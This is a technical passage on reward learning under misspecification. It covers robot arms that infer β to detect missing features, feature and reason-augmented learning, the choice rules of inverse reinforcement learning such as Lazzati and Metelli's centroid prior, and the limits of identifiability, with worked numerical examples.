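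The advantage of single scores also depends on the assumption that they can represent the preferences. In the 90 per cent cycle, a single-score model predicts 50 per cent for every pair and stays wrong by 40 percentage points however many comparisons it receives. The bound for the general method does not need that assumption. For three responses and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 40 points after 15 comparisons of each pair and continues to shrink with more.

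## A robot arm that lacks the feature people care about

A hypothesis space can also be inadequate because its designers left out a feature. Robot rewards are often weighted sums of a few features chosen in advance by engineers, who cannot foresee everything people will want from a robot at home. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies an arm with seven joints that carries a cup. A person wants the cup to stay close to the table and pushes the arm down. Distance to the table is not among the robot's features, so no choice of weights can express what she wants.

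A robot that learns by ordinary Bayesian updating will misread the push. It gives each set of weights a probability and, after each push, raises the probability of the sets that make the push more likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the set that best explains the push gains probability even if every set makes the push very unlikely. A downward push usually also changes something the robot does measure, such as the length of the path or the distance to a laptop, and the robot attributes the push to that.

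### Inferring β along with the weights

Engineers usually fix β, the reliability number in the Boltzmann formula, in advance. Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to have the robot infer β together with the weights θ. They apply the formula to whole paths, with a path's total reward in place of Q*.

The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β), a probability for each combination of the weights θ and β. After each demonstration, it multiplies each probability by P(ξ | θ, β), the chance of the demonstrated path ξ under that combination, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

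Here β measures how purposeful the person's input looks in terms of the robot's features. If some weights explain the input well, those weights combined with a high β gain the most probability. If no weights explain it well, low values of β gain probability instead. At low β every path is about equally likely whatever the weights are, so the robot learns little about them. For this to work, the weight vector θ must have a fixed length, because doubling θ and halving β would give the same probabilities.

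Suppose the robot has two features, effort and closeness to a laptop, and considers two hypotheses: the person minds only effort, or she minds only closeness to the laptop. It considers two values of β, 3 and 0.1. Three paths are possible:

| Path | Reward if she minds effort | Reward if she minds the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | −2 |
| Around the laptop | −2 | 0 |
| Low over the table | −2 | −1 |

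She guides the arm along the low path. At β = 3, this path has a probability of e⁻⁶ / (1 + 2e⁻⁶) = 0.002 under the effort hypothesis and e⁻³ / (1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁶) = 0.047 under the laptop hypothesis. A robot that keeps β fixed at 3 and starts with both hypotheses equally likely becomes 95 per cent sure that she minds the laptop, although the low path is not the best one under either hypothesis.

A robot that also infers β starts with a probability of 0.25 for each combination:

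| Hypothesis | β | Probability of the low path | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 3 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Laptop | 3 | 0.047 | 0.068 |
| Effort | 0.1 | 0.310 | 0.448 |
| Laptop | 0.1 | 0.332 | 0.480 |

The robot that infers β now gives the low value a probability of 93 per cent, and its belief in the laptop hypothesis has risen only from 50 to 55 per cent. A second identical demonstration would make the robot with fixed β 99.7 per cent sure of the laptop hypothesis, while the robot that infers β would stay at about 54 per cent. The robot that infers β still learns from input that its features can explain. If the person had taken the cup around the laptop instead, it would have become 81 per cent sure that she minds the laptop.

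To detect a missing feature, the robot finds the most likely β for each set of weights. If all of these β values are below a threshold, it treats the input as unexplained. It can then stop and ask the person, or ignore the input and carry on. For the real arm, Bobu and colleagues used 19 sets of weights, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 sample paths instead of all possible paths.

### Judging a push in real time

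This joint update is too slow while someone is pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues derived a shortcut. The robot works out how the push would bend its planned path and how much each feature would change. It then computes the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. Someone who wants to change those features should push fairly directly, so wasted effort suggests that she wants something else:

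β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets how much people are assumed to dislike effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is distance to the table. If a person pushes with strength 3 downwards and 0.5 sideways, the wasted effort is 0.5² = 0.25. If they push with strength 1 downwards and 3 in a direction that turns the cup upright, the wasted effort is 3² = 9, so β̂ is 1/36 as large.

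From earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, the robot has a record of which values of β̂ go with explained and unexplained pushes. It uses this record to estimate the probability p that its features explain the new push, and then updates the weights:

new θ = θ − α·p·(Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

Φ lists the feature totals, which count as penalties here, and α is a step size. With p = 1 this is the standard rule, and with p = 0 the weights do not change.

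### Results with real people

In the study of demonstrations, twelve people guided the arm, which held a cup of coffee, from a shelf past a laptop to just above a table. This time the robot had features for distance to the table, efficiency and closeness to the laptop, but none for distance to the person.

| What people tried to do | Feature available? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Right weights with high β from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
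| Keep the cup away from their body | No | All weights about equally likely, with the lowest β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a confident but false preference for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 together |

The false preference arose because some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. The table task was hard because the best path under the robot's formula drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy.

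Another twelve people corrected the moving arm with single pushes. The researchers then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had used different sets of features. It was significantly higher when the set included the feature the person was trying to correct (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at a missing feature still changed the other features noticeably, so a robot with fixed β would have learned something false from them.

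The final user study had 12 participants, ten of them with a technical background. Each taught the robot with both methods, fixed β and estimated β, on four tasks. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the desired path beforehand, so everyone was teaching the same thing. The researchers measured how far the weights moved during learning and the regret, defined here as the difference in feature values between the robot's path and the desired one.

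Estimating β lowered regret (p = 0.001) and reduced wandering (p = 0.0025) when the feature was missing, but made no significant difference to either when the robot had the feature. Participants reported less unintended learning with estimated β (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. This is expected, because the method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but cannot supply the missing feature.

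### Why a richer hypothesis space hides the problem

Bobu and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their work to be that a robot without the right feature can still fit the input fairly well. The robot then treats the remaining mismatch as ordinary noise. This happens more often with a richer hypothesis space, because some hypothesis will fit almost anything a person does.

We can see this in the worked example by adding a third hypothesis, that the person minds closeness to a hanging lamp, with a reward of 0 for the low path and −2 for the other two. The robot is 66 per cent sure that she minds the lamp after one low demonstration and 84 per cent sure after two. The most likely β for this hypothesis is 3, so the robot does not detect that anything is missing. It will keep the cup low only as long as the lamp stays where it is. More demonstrations in the same room would not reveal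 the mistake, but a demonstration with the lamp somewhere else could. Bobu and colleagues likewise conclude that detecting a missing feature in a rich hypothesis space takes a lot of varied data.

A low β can also come from a wrong behavioural model, and the robot cannot tell this from a missing feature. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) show in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* that one such error, a false assumption about which options a person had, can by itself lead a robot to infer the opposite of the true reward.

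### Teaching the robot a new feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had the robot extend its hypothesis space when β was low. The robot asks for feature traces, in which a person moves the arm from where the missing feature is strong to where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away. A small neural network then learns to compute the feature from raw data such as the positions of the joints and objects. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, using feature values in place of rewards. The value should fall along each trace, and all traces should have similar starting values and similar ending values. A trace with 39 recorded states, the average in their experiments, provides 741 ordered pairs. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then updates the weights using the push it could not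 explain.

An alternative is to train a network on full demonstrations to compute the whole reward from raw data. The network's hypothesis space is very large, and many of the rewards in it fit a small set of demonstrations. In three tasks with one missing feature each, the reward built from feature traces was closer to the true reward than the network's reward at every amount of data tested. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Rewards built on their features still did better than the network's, although the network had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

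The participants had an easier job than real users would, because the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who wants the robot to move "comfortably" may not know how to demonstrate that. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to cases where people teach all the features one at a time before they demonstrate how to combine them.

Learning a feature from raw data brings back the problem of ties. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (October 2026) tested a scene in which a cup stood next to a laptop and only the laptop mattered. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup, and every model they trained on traces of this motion learned to avoid both. They then kept the robot's path fixed and moved the laptop instead.

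A model given each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right feature from these edits. Two graph networks, which had to infer the relations between objects, learned to avoid too wide an area. The 2020 method did not connect the feature to the laptop at all. The edits removed the ambiguity from the data, but whether a model benefited depended on its architecture. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested how other people would edit a scene.

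### Features that the robot has but people teach poorly

Sometimes the hypothesis space contains the right feature, but the demonstrations say little about it. A person who is concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at all sorts of distances. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own β:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …)

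If β for the laptop feature is zero, every value of its weight predicts the same demonstrations, so the robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or cares but was not paying attention to it. The robot uses simulated demonstrators to estimate how much each feature usually varies between demonstrations, then looks for features that vary unusually widely. A language model removes features irrelevant to the task, and the robot names the remaining feature and asks for new demonstrations.

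Twelve people tried this on a real arm. The score was the true reward of the paths that the learned reward ranked highest, as a fraction of the full range of true rewards. New demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but lowered it by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed its current behaviour. When the robot named the feature, the learner also assumed that the new demonstrations were mainly about that feature. Without this assumption, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. When the learner made the assumption in all three conditions, their scores did not differ significantly. Much of the gain therefore came from this assumption about the demonstrator's behaviour, and naming the feature mattered mainly because it gave the learner a reason to make it.

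In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons between two paths. The robot revises its starting belief by keeping what it learned about well-taught features, discarding what it learned about poorly taught ones, and assuming that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the comparison whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Across 20 simulated set-ups, this beat the standard method by 13.0 per cent on average after five questions. In a study with 12 people, the revised starting belief and an instruction to focus on the poorly taught feature each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better together. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study did not test whether it could find them.

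Too much instruction can also do harm. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the score rose over the first few questions and then fell, because answers about that feature alone didn't show how to balance it against the others.

### Preferences given with reasons

People can also say why they prefer something. If a person always chooses a large red box over a small blue one, the choices alone don't show whether size or colour matters, just as the sorting robot's examples didn't separate colour from shape. The person can resolve this by explaining that they chose the box because it is larger.

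Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, a paper from March 2026, built a reward learner that uses such sentences. A trainable network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers φ. A language model, which stays unchanged, turns the task description into a list θ and the reason into a list ψ. The reward is the product φ·θ. The learner splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

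φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ)·ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Each part contributes separately to the reward. Training encourages the network to explain the person's choice through φ_reason. A strict version also pushes the reward from φ_rest to be equal for the two trajectories, while a looser version only encourages the reward from φ_reason to differ more between them than the reward from φ_rest does.

In their main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in half of the tasks and always blue in the others, and the researchers swapped the colours after training. The table gives the share of comparisons that the learned reward got right after the swap in the picking task, with camera images as input:

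| Training method | Trained on two tasks | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| Reasons as an additional training target | 29.0% | 80.7% |
| Split by reason, looser version | 43.3% | 96.0% |
| Split by reason, strict version | 70.7% | 96.0% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so a result of 16.7 per cent means the reward depended mostly on colour. More varied tasks helped even without reasons, presumably because they made colour a less reliable guide to the right answer. Adding reasons improved the result substantially further.

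People would not have to explain every choice. In a version of the test that used numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images, the strict method scored 82.0 per cent when every comparison came with a reason and 78.3 per cent when only a quarter did. A learner trained on the same task without reasons scored 54.0 per cent. The gain from reasons was smaller on a new task in a different simulator, where the strict method scored 66.3 per cent, compared with 54.7 per cent for comparisons alone.

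Reasons of this kind help the learner choose among rewards that its network can already represent, so they would not have helped the arm that had no feature for distance to the table. All of these experiments used simulated robots, and a program wrote the reasons, always naming something that counted in the true reward. People may give vague reasons, or mention only one of several things that mattered to them, and Hwang and colleagues have not yet tested how much of the gain would remain with reasons like these.

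## Rules for choosing one reward from an expert's demonstrations

Even if a learner has every relevant feature and knows exactly what an expert does in one environment, many rewards can explain the expert's behaviour equally well. If the learner must then act in another environment, where a door is locked or an area is off limits, those rewards can lead to very different behaviour.

### A wide gap and small rewards

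Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards are feasible when the expert acts optimally. If the reward R(s) depends only on the state, it is feasible when every state s and action a satisfy

Σ P(s′ | s, expert's action)·V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the return the expert gets from s′ onwards, and the sums run over next states. The constraints are linear in R, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them for any expert (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). A designer could exclude the zero reward by requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one. But rewards arbitrarily close to zero would remain, since dividing a reward by a million doesn't change which policy is best (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a blog article on the paper).

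Ng and Russell therefore added a preference. Among the feasible rewards up to a fixed maximum size, their method picks the one with the highest value of

Σ [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, next best action)] − λ·Σ |R(s)|

where both sums run over states. The first part favours rewards under which any departure from the expert's behaviour is costly. The second is a penalty on large rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty encourages the reward to be non-zero in only a few states, and that a larger λ gives a simpler reward.

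A corridor of three rooms shows how much depends on λ. The expert always goes right, from room 1 to room 2 to room 3, and stays there. Going left in room 1 leaves the expert in room 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the sum of the gaps comes to 1.5R₃ − 0.5R₂ − R₁. If each reward must lie between −1 and 1, the method returns:

| Penalty λ | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
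| Between 0.5 and 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a large enough penalty, the method returns the zero reward it was meant to avoid. The other three rewards all make the expert's policy the best one, but they would lead to different choices if room 3 closed. A robot with the second reward would wait in room 2, while a robot with the first or third would have no preference between rooms 1 and 2. The expert's behaviour contains no information about which λ is right.

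The choice of reward doesn't matter to someone who only wants to match the expert in the same environment. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's under the expert's true reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

### Noisy experts and priors over rewards

Maximum-entropy methods, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, start from a different behavioural model. In the later, causal version, the expert maximises the return plus a bonus for acting randomly:

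expected sum of γᵗ·[r(sₜ, aₜ) − τ·log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and τ sets the size of the bonus. Under this model, a reward of zero everywhere predicts completely random behaviour, so it no longer explains every expert. As with a Boltzmann-rational person, we can infer from the expert's probabilities how much better one action is than another. With τ = 1 and a single decision, if an expert goes left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent, the reward for left must be log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than the reward for right.

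The feasible set is much smaller under the maximum-entropy model than under the optimal model, but it still contains more than one reward. In a grid of 100 cells with five actions in each, a reward consists of 500 numbers. If the expert visits every cell, the feasible set has 500 dimensions under the optimal model and 100 under the maximum-entropy model. Lazzati and Metelli note in their work on robustness that, in the early maximum-entropy algorithms, the choice among the remaining rewards depended on the optimiser.

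Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, makes the choice rule explicit again. The designer gives every reward a prior weight, and the learner updates these weights from the demonstrations with the Boltzmann formula, as the robot arm did. As demonstrations accumulate, rewards outside the feasible set lose their weight. Those inside it keep the relative weights the designer gave them, so the choice between them depends on the prior however much data the learner has. The learner plans with the weighted average of the rewards. For designers with no special knowledge, Ramachandran and Amir suggested giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1.

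### Three objectives

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts the existing methods by how they use the feasible set F. Let L(π, r) be the loss from using policy π in the new environment if the true reward is r, that is, the highest return possible under r minus the return of π. If the new environment also limits some cost, only policies within that limit count.

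| Rule | Policy it selects |
|---|---|
| Take any feasible reward | Minimises L(π, r) for some r in F |
| Guard against the worst | Minimises the largest L(π, r) over r in F, with every reward between −1 and 1 |
| Average | Minimises the average of L(π, r) over F, with weights w(r) |

Accepting any feasible reward takes little computation, since the learner can stop at the first one it finds. Lazzati and Metelli call these methods "best-case" because they are guaranteed to work only if that reward is the true one, and cite several experiments in which such methods failed in new environments.

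The worst-case rule has a guarantee, but it can be very cautious and is generally hard to compute. It also needs a limit on the size of rewards. Multiplying a feasible reward by 1,000 gives another feasible reward and makes every loss 1,000 times as large, so without a limit the worst-case loss can be infinite for every policy. The bias that a particular limit introduces is unclear.

Averaging lies between the two. The highest possible return under r doesn't depend on the policy chosen, so minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the average return. Expected return is linear in the reward, so a policy's average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. The learner therefore only has to compute one average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid, and plan with it, although choosing the weights for that average is difficult.

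### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before the expert demonstrates anything, even though equal weighting seems to assume nothing.

Their example has two rooms. In room 1, the agent can stay or move to room 2. In room 2 it has two actions, and both keep it there. There are four deterministic policies, so a neutral prior would make each of them optimal with probability ¼. Now draw the four rewards independently from between −1 and 1, and let future rewards count almost fully. Staying in room 1 and choosing the first action in room 2 is optimal when

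r(stay in 1) ≥ r(first action in 2) ≥ r(second action in 2)

Three independent draws fall in this order with probability ⅙. In Lazzati and Metelli's terms, the policy gets a volume of 8/3 out of 16, where a neutral prior would give it 4. Staying in room 1 has probability ⅓ and leaving has ⅔, because room 2 offers two chances of a high reward and staying offers only one. A designer who uses the uniform prior therefore assumes that experts tend to go where they have more options.

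A similar bias appears with noisy experts, such as a maximum-entropy expert with τ = 1 choosing between two actions in a single state. An expert who picks each action half the time must value both equally, while one who picks them with probabilities ⅓ and ⅔ must value them log 2 ≈ 0.69 apart. Fewer pairs of numbers between −1 and 1 differ by 0.69 than are equal, so the first expert gets a weight of 2 and the second gets 1.31.

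The bias depends on the environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, the uniform prior treats all deterministic policies of an optimal expert equally on average. Because this is an average over environments, it is little help to a learner in one particular building.

### The replacement prior and its averages

To remove the bias, Lazzati and Metelli describe a reward by its consequences. Any reward under which the expert is optimal in every state can be written as

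r(s, a) = V(s) − γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′) + A(s, a)

where V(s) is the best return available from state s and A(s, a), the advantage, is the amount by which action a falls short of the best action. The advantage is 0 for the expert's action and 0 or less for the others. The uniform prior limits r. The replacement prior limits V to a range centred on zero and A to a range from −C to 0, and gives equal weight to every reward within these limits. Lazzati and Metelli also adjust the range of V for each policy so that all deterministic policies get the same total weight.

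The averages follow almost at once. Since V is as likely to be positive as negative, it averages to zero and drops out of the formula. The advantage is 0 for the expert's action and averages −C/2 for every other action. Adding a constant to all rewards and rescaling them doesn't change which policies are best, so the average reward for an optimal expert becomes:

- 1 for the expert's action in a state the expert visited
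- 0 for any other action in such a state
- 1 divided by the number of actions, for every action in a state the expert never visited

For noisy experts who visit every state, V drops out in the same way. The average is log π(a | s) in the maximum-entropy case and log [π(a | s) / highest π in s] in the Bayesian case. If an expert chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the actions' rewards are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30 under the maximum-entropy formula, and 0, −1.25 and −1.95 under the Bayesian one.

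Both formulas put the same distance between actions within a state, but they differ across states. Under the Bayesian formula, the expert's favourite action always gets a reward of 0. Under the maximum-entropy formula, it gets −0.01 in a state where the expert chose it 99 per cent of the time and −0.69 in a state where the expert was split evenly between two actions. In a new environment, a robot that plans with the maximum-entropy average therefore has a reason to seek out states where the expert was decisive, which may have nothing to do with what the expert wanted. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu, Luo and Levine considered the same logarithmic reward in 2017 and found that it can fail in new environments.

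These averages take very little computation. For an optimal expert, the learner needs no model of the environment and only has to record which states the expert visited and what the expert did there. If the rarest of ten visited states appears in a fifth of the demonstrations, 27 demonstrations are enough to compute the average exactly with 95 per cent probability, provided that each demonstration has at least as many steps as the environment has states.

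### A locked door

The three rules can give three different answers in a building with a hall, a kitchen and a side passage. The robot starts in the hall and has two actions, *forward* and *turn*:

| Place | *Forward* | *Turn* |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Leads to the kitchen | Leads to the passage |
| Passage | Leads to the kitchen | Stays in the passage |
| Kitchen | Stays in the kitchen | Stays in the kitchen |

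The expert always chooses *forward*, and so walks straight into the kitchen and stays there. Then someone locks the door between the hall and the kitchen. Choosing *forward* in the hall now leaves the robot where it is, but the route through the passage is still open.

Let x be the reward for *forward* in the hall and g the reward for *forward* in the kitchen. If every other reward is −1, the expert's policy is optimal for any x and g between −1 and 1. The demonstrations therefore don't show whether the expert wanted to be in the kitchen or just liked going forward in the hall.

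One rule lets the learner return **any feasible reward**. One such reward is 1 for *forward* in the kitchen and 0 for everything else, and the robot would take the passage. Another is 1 for *forward* in the hall and 0 for everything else, and the robot would push at the locked door forever.

Over a long run, the first few steps hardly affect the loss per step. If the robot always pushes at the door, it loses 2 per step in the worst case, which is x = −1 and g = 1. If it always takes the passage, the worst case is x = 1 and g = −1, and it again loses 2 per step. Under the rule, the robot chooses between the two by tossing a fair coin at the start, which limits the expected loss to 1 per step. The odds are even because of the limits on the rewards. If the designer had allowed g to go as high as 3, the robot would push at the door in only a third of runs.

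Under the replacement prior, the average reward is 1 for *forward* in both the hall and the kitchen, 0 for *turn* in the hall, and ½ for each action in the passage. The robot earns 1 on every step by pushing at the door. If it took the passage instead, it would earn 1 less on the first step, ½ less on the second, and no more than it would at the door afterwards. It therefore pushes at the door for ever.

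The uniform prior, which is biased between policies, sends the robot to the kitchen, whereas the prior that Lazzati and Metelli built to be neutral leaves it at the door. When future rewards count almost fully, the average feasible reward under the uniform prior is 0.17 for *forward* in the hall and 0.58 for *forward* in the kitchen, so the robot takes the passage. The kitchen's average is higher because the expert could have stayed in the passage, so staying in the kitchen had to be at least as good. The expert never had the option of staying in the hall, so no such constraint applied to x.

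### The expert's aim or the expert's conduct

Inverse reinforcement learning is attractive because a learned reward should transfer to environments where the expert's actions would no longer work. The replacement prior removes most of this advantage. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if an optimal expert visited every state and the new environment has no extra constraints, the average reward makes the expert's old policy optimal in every new environment, even if the actions now have different effects. The same holds for a Bayesian expert's most frequent actions. In these cases, a designer could copy the actions directly without learning a reward.

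Their simulations fit this description. In a 10-by-10 grid, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new grid, each arrow action moved the agent the opposite way. The policy from the average reward closely resembled the policy whose pattern of states and actions came nearest to the expert's. The main difference was that the average reward weights every state the expert visited equally, while the other policy gives more weight to states where the expert spent more time. This comparison measures how closely the agent copies the expert's behavior, which may not serve the expert's goal. If the expert had been heading for an exit on the right, an agent that repeated the action "right" in the reversed grid would move away from it.

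The copying happens because the prior makes the values V(s), which describe which states are worth reaching, average to zero. Neutrality between policies doesn't cause it, since Lazzati and Metelli show in their appendix that giving some policies more weight than others changes the average reward only in states the expert never visited. In visited states, the expert's action still gets 1 and every other action gets 0. A designer could therefore accept their criticism of the uniform prior and still reject their replacement. The replacement isn't neutral everywhere either. In one of their examples, it favours one policy over another once the environment changes.

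Copying the expert has some merit, because sometimes the conduct itself matters, as with a driver who signals before every turn, even on an empty road. And in the locked building, the demonstrations don't reveal whether the expert cared about the kitchen. Lazzati and Metelli intend their method for designers who have no further information, and they don't claim that real experts' rewards follow its prior.

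Most designers know something more, however, and a modest assumption can be enough. In the three-room corridor, a designer might assume that the reward depends only on the room. Every feasible reward then makes room 3 at least as good a place to stay as room 1 or room 2, because the expert could have stayed in room 1 but left. If someone blocked the direct way and opened a detour, the robot would have good reason to take the detour under nearly any choice rule. The same assumption would not be enough in the building with the locked door. The evidence a demonstration gives about an aim depends on which alternatives the expert turned down, and the expert there had no way to stay in the hall.

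### When the safest reward does not fit the data

Lazzati and Metelli's more general version of the worst-case rule also covers learners that output a prediction or a reward function instead of a policy. The designer supplies a loss for each possible output under each possible true reward. The rule also gives the size of the worst-case loss, so the designer can tell whether to collect more data first.

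In a simulated driving example, Alice assigns some value to passing balls, squares and triangles on a road, and the learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. It has one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The feasible rewards put the difference anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02, so the data don't settle which she prefers. The worst-case rule returns the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. A learner that used an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

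A small case shows how the safest reward to return can lie outside the feasible set. Suppose an agent must choose one of three actions and only two rewards are feasible:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feasible reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second feasible reward | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A safe reward to return | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent trained on the first reward takes action 1 and loses 1 if the second reward is the true one. An agent trained on the second takes action 2 and loses 1 if the first is true. Action 3 loses only 0.5 in either case, but neither feasible reward makes an agent choose it. Mixing the two doesn't help, because any mixture rewards action 1 or action 2 at least as much as action 3. To make sure the agent takes action 3, the learner has to return a reward such as the one in the last row, which cannot be the true reward.

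The reward with the smallest worst-case loss can also lie outside the feasible set when the aim is to get as close as possible to the true reward itself. Suppose the feasible set consists of (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and all mixtures of these, and the loss is the largest error in any of the three numbers. For each number, some feasible reward has 1 and another has −1, so only 0 is within 1 of both. The output (0, 0, 0) therefore has the smallest worst-case loss, but it is not in the feasible set because the three numbers in every feasible reward add up to at least 1.

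The same analysis supports Ng and Russell's requirement of a gap between the expert's action and the next best one, but only when the reward is used for planning in the expert's own environment. There, any reward that makes the expert's policy the only optimal one has a worst-case loss of zero. The all-zero reward is also feasible, but it makes every policy optimal, so an agent trained on it could end up with the worst policy available. Requiring a gap excludes the all-zero reward.

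A reward from outside the feasible set is safe only for its intended use. When all three actions are available, the reward (0, 0, 1) leads an agent to choose action 3, a reasonable compromise. If action 3 later becomes impossible, this reward gives actions 1 and 2 the same value, although their values differ by one point under both feasible rewards.

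## What a choice rule can guarantee when the environment changes

The choice rules for an expert's demonstrations gave different answers at the locked door. Skalse and Abate prove that no rule gets all such cases right, because two people can behave identically in one environment and want different things in another.

Suppose a robot learns from a courier who carries parcels between two buildings. The courier can cross a courtyard or use a corridor. Half of the parcels that cross the courtyard arrive dry and half arrive wet. The corridor is slow but reliable. Consider two couriers, Ana, who cares only about speed, and Ben, who also wants the parcels to stay dry:

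| | Courtyard, dry arrival | Courtyard, wet arrival | Courtyard, average | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ben's reward | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, each crosses the courtyard on 62 per cent of trips, and the robot cannot tell them apart however long it watches. Then the rainy season starts, and only 10 per cent of parcels arrive dry. The courtyard is still worth 1 to Ana, but to Ben it is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, less than the corridor. The robot should therefore keep crossing the courtyard if it works for Ana, but switch to the corridor if it works for Ben.

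### Why no rule is right for everyone

As before, f turns a reward into data, and the choice rule I turns data back into a reward. Let g turn a reward into the result the designer wants from it, here the best route in the rainy season. The rule is right for a true reward R if g(I(f(R))) = g(R). Skalse and Abate prove that a choice rule is right for every possible true reward if and only if all tied rewards lead to the same result.

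Suppose first that all tied rewards lead to the same result. The rule returns a reward that fits the data, so this reward is tied with the true one and leads to the right result.

Suppose two tied rewards, R₁ and R₂, lead to different results. Because f(R₁) = f(R₂), the rule receives the same data in both cases and returns the same reward. The robot then does the same thing in both, which is wrong in at least one of them.

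The condition depends only on the data and the intended use, so for a given pair of these, either every choice rule is right for all true rewards or no choice rule is. When none is, returning a reward from outside the feasible set doesn't help, because the second part of the proof doesn't assume that the returned reward fits the data. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If the robot crosses the courtyard with probability p, it is right for Ana with probability p and for Ben with probability 1 − p, and at least one of these probabilities is at most one half.

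### Two changes of reward that behaviour does not reveal

Skalse and colleagues proved that for noisy demonstrators of the Boltzmann or maximum-entropy type, reward functions that fit the behavior equally well can differ in exactly two ways, separately or together.

Ana and Ben differ by redistribution over next states. This raises the reward for some outcomes of an action and lowers it for others, while keeping the average for that action the same:

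Σ P(s′ | s, a)·R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·R₂(s, a, s′)

An outcome with probability zero adds nothing to the average, so its reward can be anything. In the building example, going forward from the hall always led to the kitchen before the door was locked. If rewards can depend on the next state, even a noisy expert's behaviour from that time contains no information about the reward for pushing forward and staying in the hall.

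The other change is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds the discounted change in potential to every reward:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The first step of a run adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every run from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, which doesn't affect the choice between them.

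The cancellation works only for one value of γ. Suppose an agent can go straight to a goal for a reward of 1, or make a detour that pays 0 on the first step and 4 on the second. Shaping with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 100 at the halfway point turns the detour's rewards into 90 and −96:

| | Direct route | Detour, rewards 0 and 4 | Detour, rewards 90 and −96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at γ = 0.9 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
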